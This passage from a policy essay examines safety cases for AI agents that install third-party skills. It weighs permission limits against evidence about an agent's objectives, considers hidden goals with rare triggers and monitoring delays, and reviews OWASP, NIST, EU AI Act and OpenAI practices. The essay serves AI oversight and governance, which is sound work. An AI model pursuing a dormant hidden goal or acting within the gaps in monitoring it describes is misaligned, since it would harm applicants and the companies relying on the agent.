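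A missed review shouldn't leave the agent with full powers. If the installed modules no longer match the approved list, the agent program could cut the spending limit to, say, $500 an order until someone completes the review. Work could then continue, and the company would have a reason to finish the review.

### Are limits on actions enough?

The strongest case for relying on permissions alone is that a program can enforce them and a tester can attack them directly, without anyone having to work out what goal the agent is pursuing. Companies already do this with human buyers, whose motives they can't inspect. They limit what each buyer can spend and occasionally check the accounts. If the worst choice an agent is permitted to make is buying a mediocre chair, more elaborate safeguards may cost more than they save.

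That reasoning fails when an agent can do serious harm within its permissions. An agent that shortlists job applicants can exclude people from one town without making an unauthorised call, because every shortlist it could produce is allowed. A company using such an agent needs evidence about the agent's objective. Comparing several thousand shortlists is feasible and would expose a steady bias of moderate size, though it might miss one that depends on a rare trigger. Demanding proof that the agent has no hidden goal would either block useful agents or reward impressive paperwork, because nobody can supply such proof.

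A stricter position is that high-stakes agents shouldn't extend themselves at all. This rule would keep evidence about an agent valid for longer, but it wouldn't establish that the agent is safe, because a fixed agent can still have a dormant goal and its tool servers can still change. The rule could also make agents less capable, since one agent in Mao and colleagues' tests completed far more tasks with its own skills than without them. Anyone applying the rule would also have to decide whether an ordinary memory counts as extension. It does under the definition of a module used here, but an agent with no memory of its cases would be useless for some work.

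The right position depends on what would happen if an opponent made every choice the rules permit. For the purchasing agent, the company would lose about $10,000 a year and have worse chairs, so permissions and an occasional comparison seem adequate. For the agent that shortlists applicants, the result would be intolerable. Its users therefore need evidence about objectives, and they can't keep that evidence current if the agent adds modules between assessments. In practice, the second position leads to most of the third. The agent may draft skills, but people decide when to install them.

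OpenAI takes a similar approach to its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes overlapping safeguards from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Isolation offers less protection once employees use a model with access to the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI tests the model's alignment, and how easily the company can monitor it, before allowing that access.

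A safety case should also include the time monitoring takes. In September 2026, a configuration fault gave a research agent limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A purchasing agent that placed one order a minute would place 150 in that time.

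### What current rules ask about modules

The most specific advice about modules is voluntary. In its draft list for skills, OWASP asks companies to keep an inventory of every installed skill with its version, hash, installer and last scan. It also recommends signatures, human approval of each installation and update, a way to revoke skills when an employee leaves, and fresh checks when someone moves a skill to a different agent program, which might silently drop its risk label. These measures cover much of the evidence for known modules and some of the evidence for bounded actions. OWASP also recommends watching what a skill does in a sandbox and comparing that with what the skill declares, which would catch theft more readily than favouritism. OWASP's broader list for agents includes goal hijacking as a risk but doesn't require anyone to show that an assembled agent has kept its goal. Companies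 such as Microsoft have explained how their products respond to that list, in Microsoft's case in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage with agents. Its general AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, recommends that organisations have policies for risks from third-party software and data. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a request for information on the security of AI agents. The request collects answers and imposes no duties. OWASP describes it as official acknowledgement that companies haven't solved the problem.

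The EU AI Act imposes duties mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. The agent that shortlists applicants would normally count as high-risk, but the one that buys chairs probably wouldn't. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Act exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Many registry skills would presumably fall under that exemption, leaving the provider responsible for modules whose authors don't have to give it that information or access.

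The Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to a system it bought can take on the provider's legal duties. This rule comes closer than anything else here to a trigger for reassessment, and installing a new skill could trigger it. But a hidden preference doesn't change the documented purpose, and someone would have to discover the preference to know that it affected compliance.

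Company safety cases mainly cover the base model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's November rules require a review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These reviews don't cover a skill that a customer installs afterwards.

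OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses European and Californian law, likewise covers frontier models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it defines systemic risk as a foreseeable single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A biased purchasing agent falls far short of that threshold. A compromised module used in very many agents might come close, but no single customer would see the total harm.

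Outside assessors can strengthen the part of the safety case that a customer has to take on trust. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants them to check whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether OpenAI's staff followed the stated conditions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Under a White House accord, AI companies have also promised to hire outside auditors. Those auditors could test models with other people's skills installed, but an auditor at OpenAI won't know which twenty modules a furniture buyer has added.

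Only the company that assembles the agent, or a contractor acting for it, has access to all of the installed modules, the permissions and the assigned goal. It can ask a model supplier for evidence about the base model and a registry for signatures and scan results, but it must make the argument for the whole agent on its own. It is unsettled whether anyone else shares the cost when that argument fails. Jiang and colleagues found that skill marketplaces rarely specify who is responsible for harm from a third-party skill, and that none offers credible certification. A skill's author therefore has little to gain from paying for 14,000 test decisions, and the customer who needs the result may buy too few chairs to justify them.
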